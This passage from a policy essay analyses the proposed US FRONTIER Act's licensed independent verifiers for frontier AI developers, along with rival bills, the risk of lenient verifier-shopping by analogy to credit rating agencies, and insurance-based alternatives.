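Relying on the manufacturer's own hazard rating, as the aviation law does, would be a bigger problem in AI. If an AI rule were tied to developers' own thresholds, developers would decide which findings the government had reserved for itself. The bill would help a little by having officials write the criteria for when a modified model needs a new public report, but the developer would still apply them.

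### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. Its main remedy is the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess an AI developer's risk management. IVOs resemble the competing private regulators that Clark and Hadfield proposed.

The duties grow with the size of the company:

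- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on it and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that they followed it.
- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire an IVO, which judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

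The top tier requires both high revenue and high spending, so a company that spent far more than $10 billion before earning much would not be included. King wants either high revenue or high spending to be enough.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. An applicant must submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that the plan is adequate. As *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues, the bill does little to set up the office that would carry this out. The largest developers would have to hire an IVO starting a year after the first suitable licence is issued, so this duty would never begin if nobody qualified.

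The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. This standard is much looser than the FAA's one failure in a billion flight hours. On a simple reading, a model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits would pass even with a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is only $50 billion. An IVO could read the standard more strictly, but it would have to estimate numbers that nobody knows how to estimate.

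The developer chooses its IVO. For the yearly audits of smaller developers, the bill forbids payments that depend on the result and any financial interest between the developer and the auditor. But its section on IVOs has no rule about fees and leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations.

The government would learn much more than it does now. At least every six months, the IVO must send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, listing any weaknesses and any limits on its access. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the IVO has seven more days to judge whether that is enough. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has at most 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model, including the developer's internal use of it.

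An IVO loses its licence if it misleads the government in its plan, seriously departs from that plan, stops being independent, or relies on obsolete methods. It also loses it if a model it verified turns out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it adequately. This exception gives IVOs a reason to report problems, but perhaps also to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

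### Rival proposals

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Her revisions would have the government assign verifiers to developers and guarantee the verifiers' access. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the July version as still in committee. A Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune competes with Trahan's. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites people who considered the Senate bill the only one with a chance before 2027.

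Anthropic has circulated a weaker proposal, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence, so no official would judge their competence before they started work. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The government could block a model only if the risk was imminent and exceeded 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

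In June, Anthropic had asked Congress to create a power to block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the company's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company has since said it will revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

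Connecticut has already passed a law that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) in a pilot lasting several years (Weil, 2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). A company certified by one would have an advantage in court but not full protection from lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) had proposed going further by protecting developers that opted in from liability when customers misuse their models.

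### Would developers choose lenient verifiers?

Fathom, the non-profit that Freedman runs, argues that AI changes too fast for Congress to fix testing methods in law. Competing verifiers could keep improving their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work failed in practice. King adds that private verifiers could attract former AI engineers and insurance experts. He also expects competition to reward good work, because no developer wants a verifier that is "slow or incompetent" or charges more. But careful testing is slow and expensive, so his argument partly supports the critics.

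Weil, a law professor affiliated with the Institute for Law & AI, which published his essay, expects developers to pick whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy. He doubts that licensing verifiers would solve this, because the government would need much of the same expertise to spot a lenient one, and it would be using verifiers because it lacks that expertise. He compares IVOs with credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay.

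Before 2008, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The downgrades alone don't prove that fees corrupted the ratings, because the agencies also made honest mistakes about house prices.

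*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) studied the early 1970s, when Moody's charged the companies issuing bonds while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the other two gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting defaults.

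This is strong evidence against relying on competition to keep verifiers strict, although both studies concern ordinary corporate bonds. The government also had less power over rating agencies than it would have over IVOs. A 2006 law barred the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from regulating how agencies determined their ratings, while the Under Secretary would approve each IVO's methods.

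IVOs would be more exposed in another respect, because they would have so few clients. If six developers qualified and three IVOs shared them equally, each IVO would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left. The section on IVOs doesn't stop a developer from switching or require it to explain why. American companies listed on a stock exchange must at least tell the SEC when they change auditors, and the auditor can dispute the reasons they give.

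Having the government assign the verifier, as Trahan now proposes, would remove this pressure most directly. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a similar system for rating agencies, but the SEC never adopted it. Assignment wouldn't stop an IVO's staff from hoping for a job at the developer they assess. Even Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that a competitive market fits voluntary checks "more naturally" than compulsory ones, and it leaves open the possibility of a single IVO.

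### Making insurers do the checking

Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers do the verifying. An insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay the claims, so it would have a reason to assess the danger accurately. He bases the idea on Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. By contrast, the July bill protects an IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An IVO that carelessly cleared a model would not be liable if the model then caused $5 billion in property damage.

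Insurance works least well for the largest risks, as Weil admits. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But an insurer with $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $100 million, and it could break even by charging a hundredth of the expected damage. Weil would therefore keep government oversight of extreme risks, and suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of any one developer's catastrophe, as the owners of American nuclear reactors do.

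Trout (2024) instead proposes a compulsory government insurance scheme, with a fee for each training run based mainly on computing power. A developer couldn't lower that fee by reporting less risk, but it also couldn't lower it by being safer.

Insurers also need to know whether the controls their customers claim to have really exist. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that they can't see this, and that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature without ever developing the means to verify controls. During the financial crisis, the insurer AIG needed a government rescue in 2008 after selling protection against losses on mortgage securities, even though it had every reason to price that protection correctly. Weil accepts that bearing the risk isn't enough, and wants insurers to hold enough capital to cover their promises.

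### What an IVO would fix

An independent verification organization (IVO) would prevent some of the failures seen at Boeing, where an employee's correct doubts about MCAS never left the company. Its employees wouldn't depend on the developer for promotion, and the government would receive their report at the same time as the developer. An IVO could also conclude that a developer's framework was too weak, while California can mostly check only whether the developer followed its own framework.

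It would not remove the pressure on the developer's own testers, whose results the IVO would read. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

How much an IVO would rely on those results depends on how it works. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom describes verification under an earlier draft as an independent crash test of the product. But under the July bill, IVOs would assess a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, and the bill doesn't explicitly require them to test the model. An IVO that only reviewed documents could miss whatever the developer had missed. A commentary in Fortune supports IVOs by noting that Boeing wouldn't decide alone whether a plane with a structural fault could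 fly. But the FAA had the final say on MCAS and lacked the facts to use it well. An IVO could also lack the facts it needs, because the bill gives it access to records, staff and systems only on request.

Licensing would not speed up the feedback either. If careful verification leaves a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and lenient verification leaves 2%, a careful IVO has a 95% chance of going five years without one, and a lenient IVO has a 90% chance. Officials who waited for a disaster could hardly tell the two apart. They would have to look at smaller incidents and rerun some of the IVO's tests, which requires expertise that CAISI is still short of.
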